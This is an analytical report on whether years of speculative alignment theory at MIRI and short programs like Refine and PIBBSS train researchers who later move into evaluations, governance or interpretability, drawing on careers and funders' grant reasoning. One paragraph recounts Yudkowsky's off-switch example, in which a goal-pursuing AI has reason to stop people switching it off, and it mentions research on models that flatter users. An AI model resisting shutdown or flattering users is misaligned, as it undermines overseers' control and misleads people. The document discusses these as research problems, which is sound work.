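Abram Demski joined MIRI from a doctorate in computer science at the University of Southern California, where he studied cognitive architectures (designs for how the parts of a mind fit together). He had already worked with the institute as an associate and attended its summer program. His main research program, which he calls "tiling agents", continues the earlier work on how an agent can trust its successor, which ran into the Löbian obstacle.

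MIRI described its break with the agent foundations team in 2024 as a parting of ways. Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He had been out of a job for more than a month and had no grant. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on discussions about the team's future, and later on applications for jobs and grants. He set up a page where readers could pay him directly, though he did not expect it to become his main income.

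He also reported that several people inside and outside MIRI, who presumably knew his abilities well, had advised him to continue roughly the same research. Their advice suggests that about seven years at MIRI had made him most useful as a theorist, and that colleagues did not think his skill would be worth more on an evaluations team. They may also have thought that theory mattered more than evaluations. He stayed in theory. MATS's *Abram Demski* now describes him as an independent researcher working on trust, and he has mentored newcomers through the program. His knowledge therefore reaches some people entering the field, a benefit that counting only his own jobs would miss.

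Alex Altair began independent research in agent foundations at the start of 2022. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, he wrote that he was roughly in the position of someone starting a doctorate, and he estimated that his math was at the level of a student about halfway through the first semester of graduate school. After a year he had learned a lot of technical material but produced no notable results. He hoped to have enough for a paper by the end of the third year and a substantial body of results by the end of the sixth.

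Altair was learning probability, the theory of what computers can and can't calculate, and dynamical systems (the mathematics of how things change over time). He wasn't training neural networks or running experiments. One of his research questions is how to tell whether a machine learning system contains an optimizer, meaning a process that steers the world towards particular outcomes. He thinks an answer could help people test real systems, but producing a result that evaluators could use wouldn't make him an evaluator himself.

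Altair thinks one more person would generally do more good by helping to slow AI development than by working on agent foundations. He makes an exception for himself because he is comparatively good at theory. If other theorists reason the same way and stay only when they expect to be worse at everything else, the ones who leave will be more versatile. Former theorists would then look adaptable even if working on theory had taught them nothing.

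People have also moved from machine learning into agent foundations. In March 2017 MIRI (2017) announced that it had hired Eisenstat and Marcello Herreshoff, both from Google. Eisenstat had studied pure mathematics at the University of Waterloo and then worked at Google on ways of building deep learning models automatically. He gave up machine learning for logical uncertainty, the problem of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. He was still at MIRI nine years later. He might otherwise have moved to safety experiments, so an assessment of how agent foundations affected the supply of empirical researchers should count him as a possible loss.

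Gretta Duleba managed large engineering teams at Google, became a relationship counsellor, and then ran communications for MIRI. On January 1, 2026, she began full-time work on technical alignment with John Wentworth, a theorist who studies "natural abstractions" (Duleba 2026). His idea is that very different minds will tend to settle on the same basic concepts because the world is easiest to summarise in those terms. Despite her background in computer science, Duleba found important gaps in her knowledge, and she described the first part of the year as more study than new thought. A few hours of explanation from Wentworth give her about a week of material to work through.

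A few hours of an expert's time each week keeps a theory student busy full time. The larger loss is the student's year, which an experienced engineering manager spends studying instead of managing, in a field that needs managers.

In 2016 Paul Christiano wrote an influential proposal for aligning AI built with existing methods, and he later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does mathematical work on understanding neural networks. He became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, and by 2026 he had returned to ARC as its executive director. ARC hopes to explain, step by step, why a network behaves as it does, and to use those explanations to predict when it will misbehave. The program is speculative by Christiano's own estimate, though it is not agent foundations. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes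 its researchers unnecessary. Counting smaller benefits too, he thinks the next few years of its work might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%.

Christiano said he was passing up many other options to work on ARC's research. His reasons all concern what the research might achieve if it works and what might happen if current safety methods fail. He didn't argue that ARC's staff would be useful elsewhere if the research fails. For someone who believes his numbers, the benefit of training researchers makes little difference to whether the research is worth doing.

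### Leaving AI research

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen studied mathematics at the University of Chicago and took leave from a doctoral program in logic at Berkeley to join MIRI in June 2017. Before that, he had helped Garrabrant, Critch, Taylor and Soares write *Logical Induction*, MIRI's best-known mathematical result. The paper shows how to assign probabilities to unproved statements by imagining a market in which traders bet on them. The method sets prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. That condition implies many of the properties that sensible probabilities ought to have.

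Benson-Tilsen describes himself as formerly in alignment at MIRI and now in human intelligence enhancement, and he runs the Berkeley Genomics Project. Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead* reports that after seven years at MIRI he had concluded that neither he nor anyone else was smart enough to solve the alignment problem. He moved to his new work in the hope that more intelligent people might solve it. This work still aims to reduce the risk from AI, but it isn't interpretability, evaluations or governance, and what he learned about logical uncertainty presumably has little use in genetics.

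In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, Benson-Tilsen, writing online as tsvibt, told prospective theorists to expect less money, fewer jobs, less mentoring and fewer collaborators, because the most important problems are hard for outsiders to judge. He said the advice was not for readers who mainly wanted a job in the field. He also warned against taking a loosely related job and convincing oneself that it deals with the hard part of alignment. This is nearly the opposite of the training argument, in which a related job is a benefit even if the original research fails. People disagree about whether leaving theory is a loss, and Benson-Tilsen would probably regard many of the moves that defenders celebrate as people giving up.

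His view of agent foundations is mixed. In an exchange with readers, he compared solving alignment to reaching the moon with the technology of ancient Greece. In his analogy, most current alignment research is like making nicer sketches of the moon with the naked eye, and some interpretability is like learning to grind stone, which might one day lead to telescopes. Most agent foundations work is like "mathematicians screwing around", who would eventually arrive at the calculus that rocket builders need, but would take a very long time. He called this a healthy sort of research for a community to have. He is disappointed with the work's prospects, but that doesn't mean he regrets doing it.

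Others have left AI altogether. Kaj Sotala, who did research for MIRI and for the organisation now called the Center on Long-Term Risk, makes his living as an emotion coach and writer. He may be happy with the change, but he wouldn't appear on a list of successful alumni. Anyone who claims that a given share of former researchers went on to useful safety work has to include people like him in the denominator.

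### Research that outsiders could not read

In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", because it wanted to avoid helping anyone build dangerous AI sooner. A researcher who works under such a policy for several years may leave with very little to show a new employer.

Demski says highly secretive research at MIRI left him somewhat burned out because he found it hard to see how it would ever do any good. People there always had the idea that something would happen if the team found something good enough, but it was unclear, at least to him, what that would be. He also thinks secrecy slowed the research significantly by removing the feedback that public work receives, though some people at MIRI disagreed. Theorists already get little feedback on their choice of problems, and they would have had even less under the policy. Demski does agree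 that some work should be secret, particularly work that could make AI more dangerous.

Publication dates give some idea of the policy's effect on a researcher's record. The last part of *Embedded Agency*, which Demski wrote with Garrabrant, appeared online on November 15, 2018, one week before MIRI announced the policy. His MATS biography still describes him as best known for it. The policy is only one possible explanation, since *Embedded Agency* was unusually popular. Still, an employer would have had to ask Demski's colleagues what he had learned at MIRI after 2018.

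Edward Kmett, a well-known programmer who joined MIRI in 2018, was an exception to the policy. He told other programmers that his work would stay open. He expected more pressure to produce good work, because outsiders might judge the whole institute by the one researcher who mainly published.

Donors had trouble judging the research too. MIRI's year-end fundraiser brought in about $2.5 million in 2017, $952,000 in 2018 and $601,000 in 2019. According to Timelines, MIRI listed its disclosure policy among the possible reasons for the poor result in 2019. It also listed lower cryptocurrency prices, which may well have mattered more, since a single donor had given about $764,000 in Ether in 2017. Other explanations were changes in tax law and a feeling among donors that MIRI needed the money less than before.

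A MIRI employee has since said that people somewhat exaggerate how much the institute withheld for safety reasons. The employee also thought a large research effort in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, although essentially nothing came of it. So some of the unpublished work may have failed, and publishing all of it might not have impressed employers either. It would at least have shown them how a candidate approached a hard problem and responded when the approach failed.

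MIRI's secrecy policy also biases what we can learn about former researchers' careers. People who published before the policy, or were exempt from it, are easier to find and credit, while those who spent those years on unpublished engineering and then took ordinary software jobs are almost impossible to trace. The well-known alumni have therefore probably done better than the average former researcher, though nobody outside MIRI can say by how much.

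### How they got the jobs

Careers like those of Hubinger, Barnett and Turner show that people can move from speculative theory to experiments or policy. They are much weaker evidence that theory made the moves possible, and in several cases the order of events counts against that. Before joining MIRI, Hubinger had worked at OpenAI and Barnett had been through MATS. Garrabrant arrived in December 2015 with a doctorate in mathematics from UCLA and was the main author of *Logical Induction*, which MIRI announced nine months later, so he was evidently very able when MIRI hired him.

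MIRI's governance team provides a rough comparison. In early 2024 the team consisted of Thiergart and Barnett, and Stewart reported that it hoped to have five to eight people by the end of the year. Its website has biographies of four researchers, including Thiergart, who has since given up the lead. Aaron Scher has a psychology degree and spent a year learning about AI safety before joining MATS. He then managed research teams working on interpretability and on models that flatter their users. David Abecassis designed video games, including the strategy game Teamfight Tactics, and then studied competition between the United States and China at MATS. Thiergart did her activation steering experiments at MATS too.

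All four had been through MATS, and only Barnett had first done technical alignment research at MIRI. So MIRI, which had done the most to develop agent foundations, mostly filled its governance jobs with people from a mentorship program that lasts a few months. This doesn't prove that MATS trained them, since it is highly selective and all four had other experience. The agent foundations researchers also may not have wanted the jobs. But MIRI clearly didn't require years of theoretical research, even though it knew well what that research involves.

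The people MIRI never hired may be the most informative cases. When a reader asked Hubinger what MIRI could do better, he said he wished it would hire more researchers because its bar was too high. If he was right, MIRI turned away people who could have done the work, and some of them presumably went straight into experiments or policy without MIRI's training.

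## What funders thought they were paying for

MIRI's funders had to estimate its value long before anyone could see where its researchers would end up. The fullest outside assessment from that period is Open Philanthropy's 2016 review, done before it gave MIRI a $500,000 grant. MIRI was outside academia, and few people clearly had the background to judge its papers, so Open Philanthropy set up an elaborate process to evaluate their quality.

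### The 2016 review

MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Four were about logical uncertainty, and one was about how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know whether one more recruit would contribute anything valuable.

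Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Olah and Amodei later co-founded Anthropic. Two advisers reviewed each of the four written papers in detail. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed these papers anonymously. The fifth result, which became *Logical Induction*, was still confidential, so only Christiano and an Open Philanthropy program officer assessed it. The officer also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and talked to its staff many times. Finally, the advisers and Open Philanthropy's staff met for a day to compare impressions.

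Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on getting theorem-proving software to reason about its own proofs, work that its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, and that agent foundations had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other research it could fund. It was tentative about the second conclusion because some advisers thought versions of the research could be valuable if done well. But the advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

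Open Philanthropy decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, mainly because it had doubts about the research the money would support. The grant would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers, at $250,000 to $375,000 a year each. A funder who thought that a few years of agent foundations work was a good way to produce safety researchers could have funded several with this grant.

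### The case for the $500,000

Open Philanthropy made the smaller grant partly because it thought its verdict might be wrong, hoped for better results from MIRI's newer machine-learning agenda, and wanted to recognise MIRI's early work in describing the alignment problem. Part of the money was also meant to thank senior staff for the time they had spent on the review. Because the grant had so many purposes, nobody can tell how much of the $500,000 was for training. Open Philanthropy said it could have defended any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year.

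It did expect the grant to increase the supply of technical researchers who think carefully about AI safety. It also guessed that MIRI would generally not draw them away from places where they would do more good, such as the top AI labs. The strong form of the training claim needs this kind of judgement about what researchers would otherwise have done, but the guess was an impression with no figures to support it. Eisenstat's move from Google to MIRI the following March doesn't show that the guess was wrong, since he might never have worked on safety at Google.

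When Open Philanthropy wrote of a larger supply, it seems mostly to have meant more people doing safety research at MIRI. It did not argue that they would leave and become useful in evaluations or policy. It came closer to describing training as a byproduct when it said MIRI had "inspired, assisted, and/or incubated" other people who seemed to be doing useful work. But it didn't name or count them, and MIRI could have inspired somebody who had only read its essays. The review does name two organisations that received substantial early support from MIRI, though neither exists to teach agent foundations. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) runs workshops on reasoning, and SPARC is a summer program for talented high-school students.

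Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. If so, a proper count of the researchers MIRI added to the field has to subtract those it discouraged, who would not appear on any list of alumni.

### The unsupervised graduate student

Open Philanthropy asked its advisers how much work the submitted results represented in total. According to its summary, they put it at about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They thought a supervised student would be substantially more productive.

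This comparison is harsh, because the four written papers alone had seven authors, though they had also written other things in that time. One critic also thought it unfair, and argued that anyone who left a bright student alone with AI safety for a few years should be delighted to get back something like MIRI's work. The critic added that the reviewers had judged how hard the theorems were, when the real aim was to find the right concepts. One of the reviewers replied that they cared a lot about the concepts too. Some of the outside reviewers did ask why MIRI's definitions were the right ones for the problem it wanted to solve, which supports this reply.

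For training, the remark about supervision matters more than the estimate of total output. A supervisor can tell a student that someone has already solved a problem, or that a proof is needlessly complicated. One reviewer called MIRI's researchers "smart guys" who had "no real computer science sensibilities". Another could not tell whether a complicated proof was necessary or came from not knowing the relevant literature. These comments suggest that MIRI selected able people but didn't give them some of the training that an ordinary doctoral program provides. But output doesn't directly measure learning, and working without help may have made them more independent.

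### What MIRI expected

MIRI had expected reviewers to be mostly unimpressed. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, published the odds he had given before the reviews. He gave each of the four written papers between an 8% and a 25% chance of being called good by an outside reviewer. His most likely answer was "meh" for three of them and "bad" for the fourth, an unfinished draft by Kosoy. He was broadly right, though he had given only a 10% chance of a good review to the Fallenstein and Kumar paper that impressed its reviewer.

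MIRI expected reviewers to be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If it was right, their reaction is little evidence against the work. But then hardly any outside review could count against the work, and a funder has to rely on MIRI's own judgement.

Soares attributed some of the disagreement to mathematical intuition about which problems are worth pursuing, which he had found very hard to convey. After 100 hours of study by its program officer, Open Philanthropy was still not confident that it fully understood the research. A defender of long stays at MIRI could argue that this intuition is tacit knowledge that takes years among the researchers to learn, while a sceptic could argue that there may not be much to learn. The 100 hours of study can't settle which of them is right, but a former MIRI researcher would presumably have had just as much trouble explaining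 these intuitions to an evaluations team.

Yudkowsky described a simpler way for the research to benefit people outside MIRI. In an email before the reviews, he used the example of an AI system with an off switch. A system that pursues a goal has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, so holding the switch might be dangerous. Stuart Armstrong had proposed a way to make the system indifferent to being switched off. The proposal didn't work, but a student who has read it knows the problem is unsolved and won't assume a solution. Yudkowsky thought much of the benefit to the world came from getting more people to this stage, and that doing so did not depend on complex mathematics.

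He was describing a kind of education that students can get by reading papers such as *Embedded Agency*. That is a better reason for paying a few people to write clearly about such problems than for funding more people to spend years at MIRI.

### Larger grants, with less said about training

In 2017 the program officer who had done the 100 hours of study went through the case for agent foundations again. The officer thought that even if the research reached a high level of maturity, it had only about a 10% chance of significantly helping anyone build aligned AI. The officer started at about 20%, mainly because advanced AI might not resemble the theory at all and few AI researchers found the theory promising, then lowered the estimate to 10% because other alignment research might make the theory unnecessary.

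The officer also expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants to come from increasing the number of people with a deep knowledge of both machine learning and its risks. Agent foundations seemed significantly less useful for this than other safety research, again because so few AI researchers had taken it up, so in the earlier inequality the officer thought B was smaller than B′. The officer argued that a research direction builds the field well only if it is among the most promising available, and explicitly rejected the idea of funding unpromising work because it attracts people.

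The officer still wanted to support some agent foundations research, since hardly anyone else would and it might be more important than it looked. This is close to the opposite of the usual training defence. The officer saw the training benefit as a reason to prefer other programs, and kept funding this one because the research had a small chance of succeeding.

Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The annual amount, $1.25 million, was two and a half times the 2016 rate and not far below the amount it had refused. The main new evidence was a very positive review of *Logical Induction* by an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in safety. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field, so it worried less that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement. On balance, its advisers' views still left it sceptical, but it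 now had a stronger case that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. It did not mention the supply of researchers, so the increase came from a better opinion of the research (pV in the inequality) and not from anything it had learned about MIRI's trainees.

The next grant did pay for some training. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records $2,652,500 over two years, partly for MIRI's summer fellows, workshops and internships. MIRI could choose how to divide the money between these programs and its research. Open Philanthropy did not say what it hoped the fellows and interns would do afterwards. A committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements, and Open Philanthropy said it saw the pros and cons much as before.

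In 2020 it gave MIRI another $7,703,750, which brought these four grants to about $14.6 million. The separate grant for MIRI's retraining stipends was about 1% of that total.

### Betting on a person or on an idea

The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that makes many small grants to individuals, was unusually frank about its reasons. The explanations in its *April 2019* (2019) and *August 2019* (2019) often distinguish a fund manager's opinion of the research from the manager's opinion of the person.

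| Recipient | Amount | View of the research | View of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner | $30,000 | Very unlikely to help much with the core problems | Works in a way that others should copy |
| Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan, David Girardo | $30,000 each | Promising | The manager learns a lot from talking to them |
| Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel | $30,000 | Could significantly advance MIRI's agenda | Has good research taste and thinks clearly |
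| Alexander Siegenfeld | $20,000 | Promising | Technically able and thinks clearly |
| Joar Skalse | $10,000 | His earlier theoretical work was very useful | Did it with relatively little background |
| David Manheim | $30,000 | Not exciting | Has good judgement about what to work on |
| Stag Lynn | $23,000 | Not yet chosen | Smart, productive and altruistic |

Turner's grant is the clearest example of a bet on a person. He was a doctoral student trying to define mathematically how much an AI system changes its surroundings, so that designers could limit the change. Oliver Habryka, the manager who recommended the grant, liked how Turner worked but did not want anyone to read the grant as an endorsement of this research direction. Turner had read and publicly reviewed many mathematics textbooks, started on open problems before he had finished studying, and asked for criticism early. He later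 became good at experiments, as someone betting on him would have expected.

Habryka was also betting partly on Turner's ideas. He said he would probably not have recommended the grant, or at least not one so large, if researchers he trusted had not been excited about them. Turner was already working on alignment, and the money was meant to let him spend less time teaching undergraduates and more on research. It therefore probably sped up his work rather than adding a researcher to the field.

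The grants to Kunapuli, Srinivasan and Girardo were closer to bets on ideas. Alex Zhu recommended all three for almost the same reasons, and MIRI's researchers were to judge the quality of the results. Benson-Tilsen, then at MIRI, had vouched for Girardo and later vouched for Siegenfeld. MIRI had offered Gietelink Oldenziel an internship, which Zhu took as a sign that his work on self-reference was good. MIRI was thus screening theorists for another funder, which is useful when a fund has little time to check applicants. This is evidence that contact with MIRI helped people get grants, but not that MIRI had taught them much.

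Skalse's grant fits less well with the claim that theory trains people for experiments, because he was a successful young theorist who still thought he needed to learn machine learning separately. He had co-authored Hubinger's 2019 paper on AI systems with goals of their own, which Habryka ranked as probably the second most important piece of alignment writing of the previous year, after *Embedded Agency*. Skalse asked for money to replicate papers and train models so that he could do productive safety research sooner.

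The fund's grant to Lynn supported him personally and barely specified his work. He planned to spend a year on programming, neuroscience and game theory, among other things. Zhu judged that this would make him more useful than finishing his undergraduate degree or taking a full-time job. Funders rarely state the counterfactual this directly. But much of the evidence, such as a gold medal in a national mathematics competition, was about ability he already had. Habryka called success in such competitions one of the best available predictors of good work on AI safety. If he is right, the selection of able people would explain a lot of what the fund's recipients later achieved.

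In April 2019 the fund also gave MIRI $50,000 and CFAR $150,000. Habryka praised MIRI's research and the competence of its staff, but kept the grant small because MIRI was already well funded. He supported CFAR because he thought its workshops had improved how people reason, made some of them much more effective, and drawn others into the field. The larger grant went to the organisation whose business was training, but CFAR had also skipped its last fundraiser and might have had to let staff go without the money.

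Habryka called *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that MIRI's co-founder Yudkowsky published free online, very likely the single most important way of recruiting productive alignment researchers. Yudkowsky deserves the credit for that rather than agent foundations, so some of the people who came to MIRI through the novel would have wanted to work on AI safety even if MIRI had never proved a theorem.

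### How far to trust the funders

These funders knew far more about MIRI and the individuals than an outsider could. They wrote down most of their reasons before they knew how people's careers would turn out, so they couldn't pick out the successes afterwards and explain them. Open Philanthropy had no obvious motive to exaggerate the value of training people at MIRI, since it had publicly criticized MIRI's research.

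But the people who knew the grantees well were also close to them. Lynn was living with Zhu when the fund awarded Lynn's grant, Srinivasan had founded a company with Zhu, and Siegenfeld was an old friend. The managers disclosed these connections, and Habryka added his own assessment of Lynn. Open Philanthropy's most optimistic adviser, Christiano, had collaborated with MIRI. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might be optimistic because he understood the problem better. That is plausible, but working with MIRI could also have made him more sympathetic to it.

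The funders also published little that would help check their forecasts. Open Philanthropy planned a deeper reassessment of MIRI after two years. To renew the grant then, it would probably want a clearer case for the research, impressive results from the newer agenda, or some other new positive impact. Training researchers could have counted as such an impact, but when Open Philanthropy explained its 2017 and 2019 grants, it didn't say how many people had entered useful work because of MIRI.

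Even a careful check would be difficult because the numbers are small. Habryka expects a few individuals and projects to account for much of the total impact. If so, one researcher like Turner could justify a dozen grants that led nowhere, and a fund with one such success might have chosen well or been lucky.

### Theory and training in 2025 and 2026

Recent funders are still open to some theory, but of a different kind. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for technical safety research. It was open to newcomers and noted that many researchers had already switched into safety from other fields. People who can switch directly don't need to spend several years on agent foundations first.

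The accompanying guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), describes 21 research areas. They include theoretical work on what neural networks tend to learn and on estimating how likely a model is to misbehave in rare cases. Another area is "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence", so Open Philanthropy was still willing to consider long shots. Agent foundations is not one of the 21, though a researcher could presumably propose it as a moonshot.

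In 2025 Open Philanthropy listed increasing the number of people in the field as a separate funding goal, alongside technical and policy work. A funder that budgets separately for training has less reason to count it as a hidden benefit of a research grant, and can compare a speculative program's trainees with those of a program designed to train people.

People interested in alignment are also less scarce than they were in 2016, when Open Philanthropy said that few people worked full-time on the risks of advanced AI. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions for the first round of its Alignment Project, which has £27 million in funding, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. It assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team, and has announced 60 grantees. A program that mainly gets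 people interested is worth less to a funder who already turns away most applicants, although the field still lacks experienced researchers to supervise newcomers.

Funders can also train researchers through ordinary research grants. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, offered up to $5 million or more for projects of one to three years on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of frontier AI. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), a notice of the offer for people choosing careers, lists skill-building as one of the benefits, alongside direct impact, and skill-building counts towards B′.

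Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also helps to train grantmakers. Its staff mentor fellows who assess proposals, interview experts and help write future calls for research, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. One mentor, Jake Mendel, was a research scientist at Apollo Research before he began making grants.

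## Programs set up to train speculative researchers

MIRI hired most of the people described so far to do research. Other programs admitted people for a few weeks or months with the stated aim of teaching them speculative research. These programs could be a cleaner test of the training claim, because each cohort starts and finishes together and the organisers know who was in it.

MIRI ran some of the earliest programs: small research workshops, a summer fellows program, and workshops for computer scientists. Soares and Demski each attended one before joining MIRI's staff. They are good examples of recruitment, but they are easy to find because they joined MIRI itself, and their careers don't show what share of participants took up safety work anywhere. Measuring that share would require tracing everyone on the attendance lists, including the computer scientists who went back to their old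 jobs. The programs are old enough for such a count to be informative.

### Refine's five participants

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, ran a program called Refine from August to October 2022, with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. Adam Shimi, who organised it, thought alignment needed many more people trying different approaches. He argued from the history of science that discoveries in confusing subjects tend to come from many partly wrong attempts, which somebody may later combine. Participants spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how alignment researchers can know anything about future systems. For the next ten weeks they wrote up ideas, got criticism and tried again. Shimi mentored all five participants himself because he worried that specialists would draw newcomers into their own approaches.

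Shimi set a hard target of producing conceptual researchers with radically different agendas of their own, comparable to Christiano, Kosoy or Hubinger. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), he reported that none of the five participants had met it a few weeks after the program ended. Two were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from existing ones. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

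The participants were much happier with Refine. In an exit survey, all five said that they would highly recommend it and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Shimi, who had mentored them for three months, collected the answers, and with only five respondents, nobody was really anonymous. The participants had also posted about 25 pieces on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research.

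Five established researchers, including Kosoy and Hubinger, had agreed in advance to assess at least some of the work. Conjecture did not publish individual assessments of the participants. Shimi wrote only that several alignment researchers thought the participants understood the problem deeply by the end. Other feedback was negative, but he gave the praise extra weight because he finds people in the field generally negative. Some participants had already worked on alignment before they arrived, so Refine does not account for everything they understood when they left.

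Shimi blamed the design of the program. He had advertised it on websites and chat groups used by effective altruists and rationalists (a community interested in better reasoning), so he was never going to get a linguist or a sociologist. He thought participants needed to want to start on conceptual alignment at once, cope with the strain of working alone, produce original ideas, and change course after mistakes. Most of the five did well on these traits, but each needed to improve on at least one. He had also spent much of the teaching time on his own concepts. He now thought participants should first have surveyed the existing research and looked for as many flaws in it as they could.

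Shimi then came to doubt the program's goal. He argued that creating researchers in the hope that they will work out what to do passes the hard part of the problem to the next generation. That might be sensible with decades to spare, but he thought he had little time and a promising approach of his own. He also thought he was worse at field-building than nearly everyone else he knew who did it. Conjecture planned no second cohort, and Shimi went back to research. His case is awkward for anyone who defends speculative work on the grounds that it trains researchers, because the organiser himself came to think that his own research was worth more than the training.

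A commenter who had discussed Refine with Shimi thought he was being too harsh. The commenter said that even a program that did everything right would rarely produce a truly new direction, and that the most likely form of success was a variation on an existing approach. By that standard, at least two of the five succeeded. The commenter agreed that three months was too short, but would be comfortable running a longer program only if it left participants at least as productive as they would have been elsewhere. That concern is valid, and it applies even more to a job that lasts for years.

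What the five did later looks better than Shimi's score. Two of them, Paul Bricman and Chin Ze Shen, can be traced only by name, so there is a small chance of mistaken identity.

Bricman moved into evaluations. A year after Refine, *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed a way to test whether language models know dangerous things, such as how to make a biological weapon. An ordinary benchmark comes with its correct answers, which would help a terrorist, so Bricman proposed publishing only a scrambled form of each answer. Anyone can scramble a model's answer the same way and check whether the two match, but recovering the original answer from its scrambled form is very hard. He later co-wrote, with 32 others, a survey of technical problems in AI governance.

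*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) also gives some idea of which skills carry over to technical governance. It suggests 24 problem areas for people trained in machine-learning theory, 17 for cryptographers, and only four for mathematicians and statisticians. A theorist who moves into the field would therefore have more problems to choose from after learning some machine learning or cryptography, neither of which Refine taught.

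Chin went into governance. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) covers six kinds of catastrophe, including cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and traces the steps by which an initial hazard might lead to harm. Linda Linsefors has organised AI Safety Camp, a part-time research program for newcomers, and worked on interpretability. She was an independent co-author of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which split a small language model's parameters into pieces that each do a small part of what the model has learned.

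The other two stayed in theoretical alignment. In *Orthogonal*, Leake announced a European nonprofit for agent foundations that hoped to make significant progress on alignment within months or years. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel became an organiser of mathematical alignment research. By October 2026, he had signed announcements of three theoretical conferences, several training programs and a planned alignment journal. Many of these belong to Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, which was launching three more fellowship cohorts before the end of the year.

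So three of the five have done some work in evaluations, governance or interpretability, a far higher share than among the MIRI researchers of 2016. This is what we would expect from a program that misses its main goal if the training claim is true. But being one of 33 authors on a paper doesn't show what someone mainly works on, and five people is a very small sample. Two of the five had been deeply involved with the field before Refine, and two more had thought about alignment a lot on their own. Gietelink Oldenziel had won a research grant three years before the program. If Refine contributed much to these careers, it did so in three months, which is an argument for short programs rather than years of speculative research.

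### Scientists from other fields

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) did better than Refine at finding people from outside the usual community. It pairs researchers in fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, physics, philosophy and economics with alignment mentors. The premise is that these fields already contain some knowledge about intelligent behaviour that would help with AI. Its first fellowship, in the summer of 2022, had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. It lasted twelve weeks, after a six-week reading group on AI risk, and fellows received $3,000 a month.

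This design is promising for the training claim because a neuroscientist who had never thought about AI risk is much more likely to be an additional researcher than someone who already reads alignment websites. PIBBSS judged that the fellowship had a significant counterfactual impact on 12 of the 20 fellows, largely because many of them had known little or nothing about the subject. It also judged that at least 11 to 15 had gained significant exposure to AI risk and at least six to ten had made interesting progress on promising research.

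The organisers made all these judgements themselves, before the next summer's fellowship. They knew the fellows well, but they were also applying for money to run the program again. Some fellows had changed their research direction or taken jobs, but PIBBSS did not say how many, and the figure of 12 is not a count of career changes. PIBBSS had feared that people from such varied fields would not commit to alignment in the long run. It had seen no evidence of this, but said it was largely too early to tell.

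Ten of the 14 mentors answered a survey, which provides a partly independent check. Eight of them said the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done, and six of those eight said it was better. Experienced mentors are scarce, so it matters whether a program wastes their time, and its budget wouldn't show that. The survey didn't measure what the fellows learned, though, and the four mentors who didn't reply may have been less pleased.

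Outsiders had trouble judging the research. PIBBSS thought its fellows had shared too little of their progress in writing, partly because those with academic careers preferred to wait and write a paper. When a reader asked why the organisers had not linked to the work they praised, the organisers said much of it was still unpublished and offered evaluators a fuller report on request.

Their comparison of research areas is more informative than the totals, because it includes a disappointment.

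| Area | Fellows (approx.) | Projects | How PIBBSS thought it went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 5 | 4 | Among the most consistent |
| Alignment of complex systems | 4 | 3 | Among the most consistent |
| Digital minds and brain-inspired alignment | 2 | 2 | Among the most consistent |
| Foundations of aligning machine-learning systems | 5 | 5 | Varied more, and mentors were less excited |
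| Ethics of machine learning | 2 | 2 | No comparison |
| Experiments and applications | 2 | 2 | No comparison |

Even in the three areas with the most consistent progress, only about half the projects gained momentum. PIBBSS attributed these areas' relative success to vocabulary. In its view, a philosopher or physicist who turns to agent foundations finds questions much like those in their old field, and needs only a little guidance towards the ones that matter for AI. PIBBSS expected the benefit to safety to be mostly indirect.

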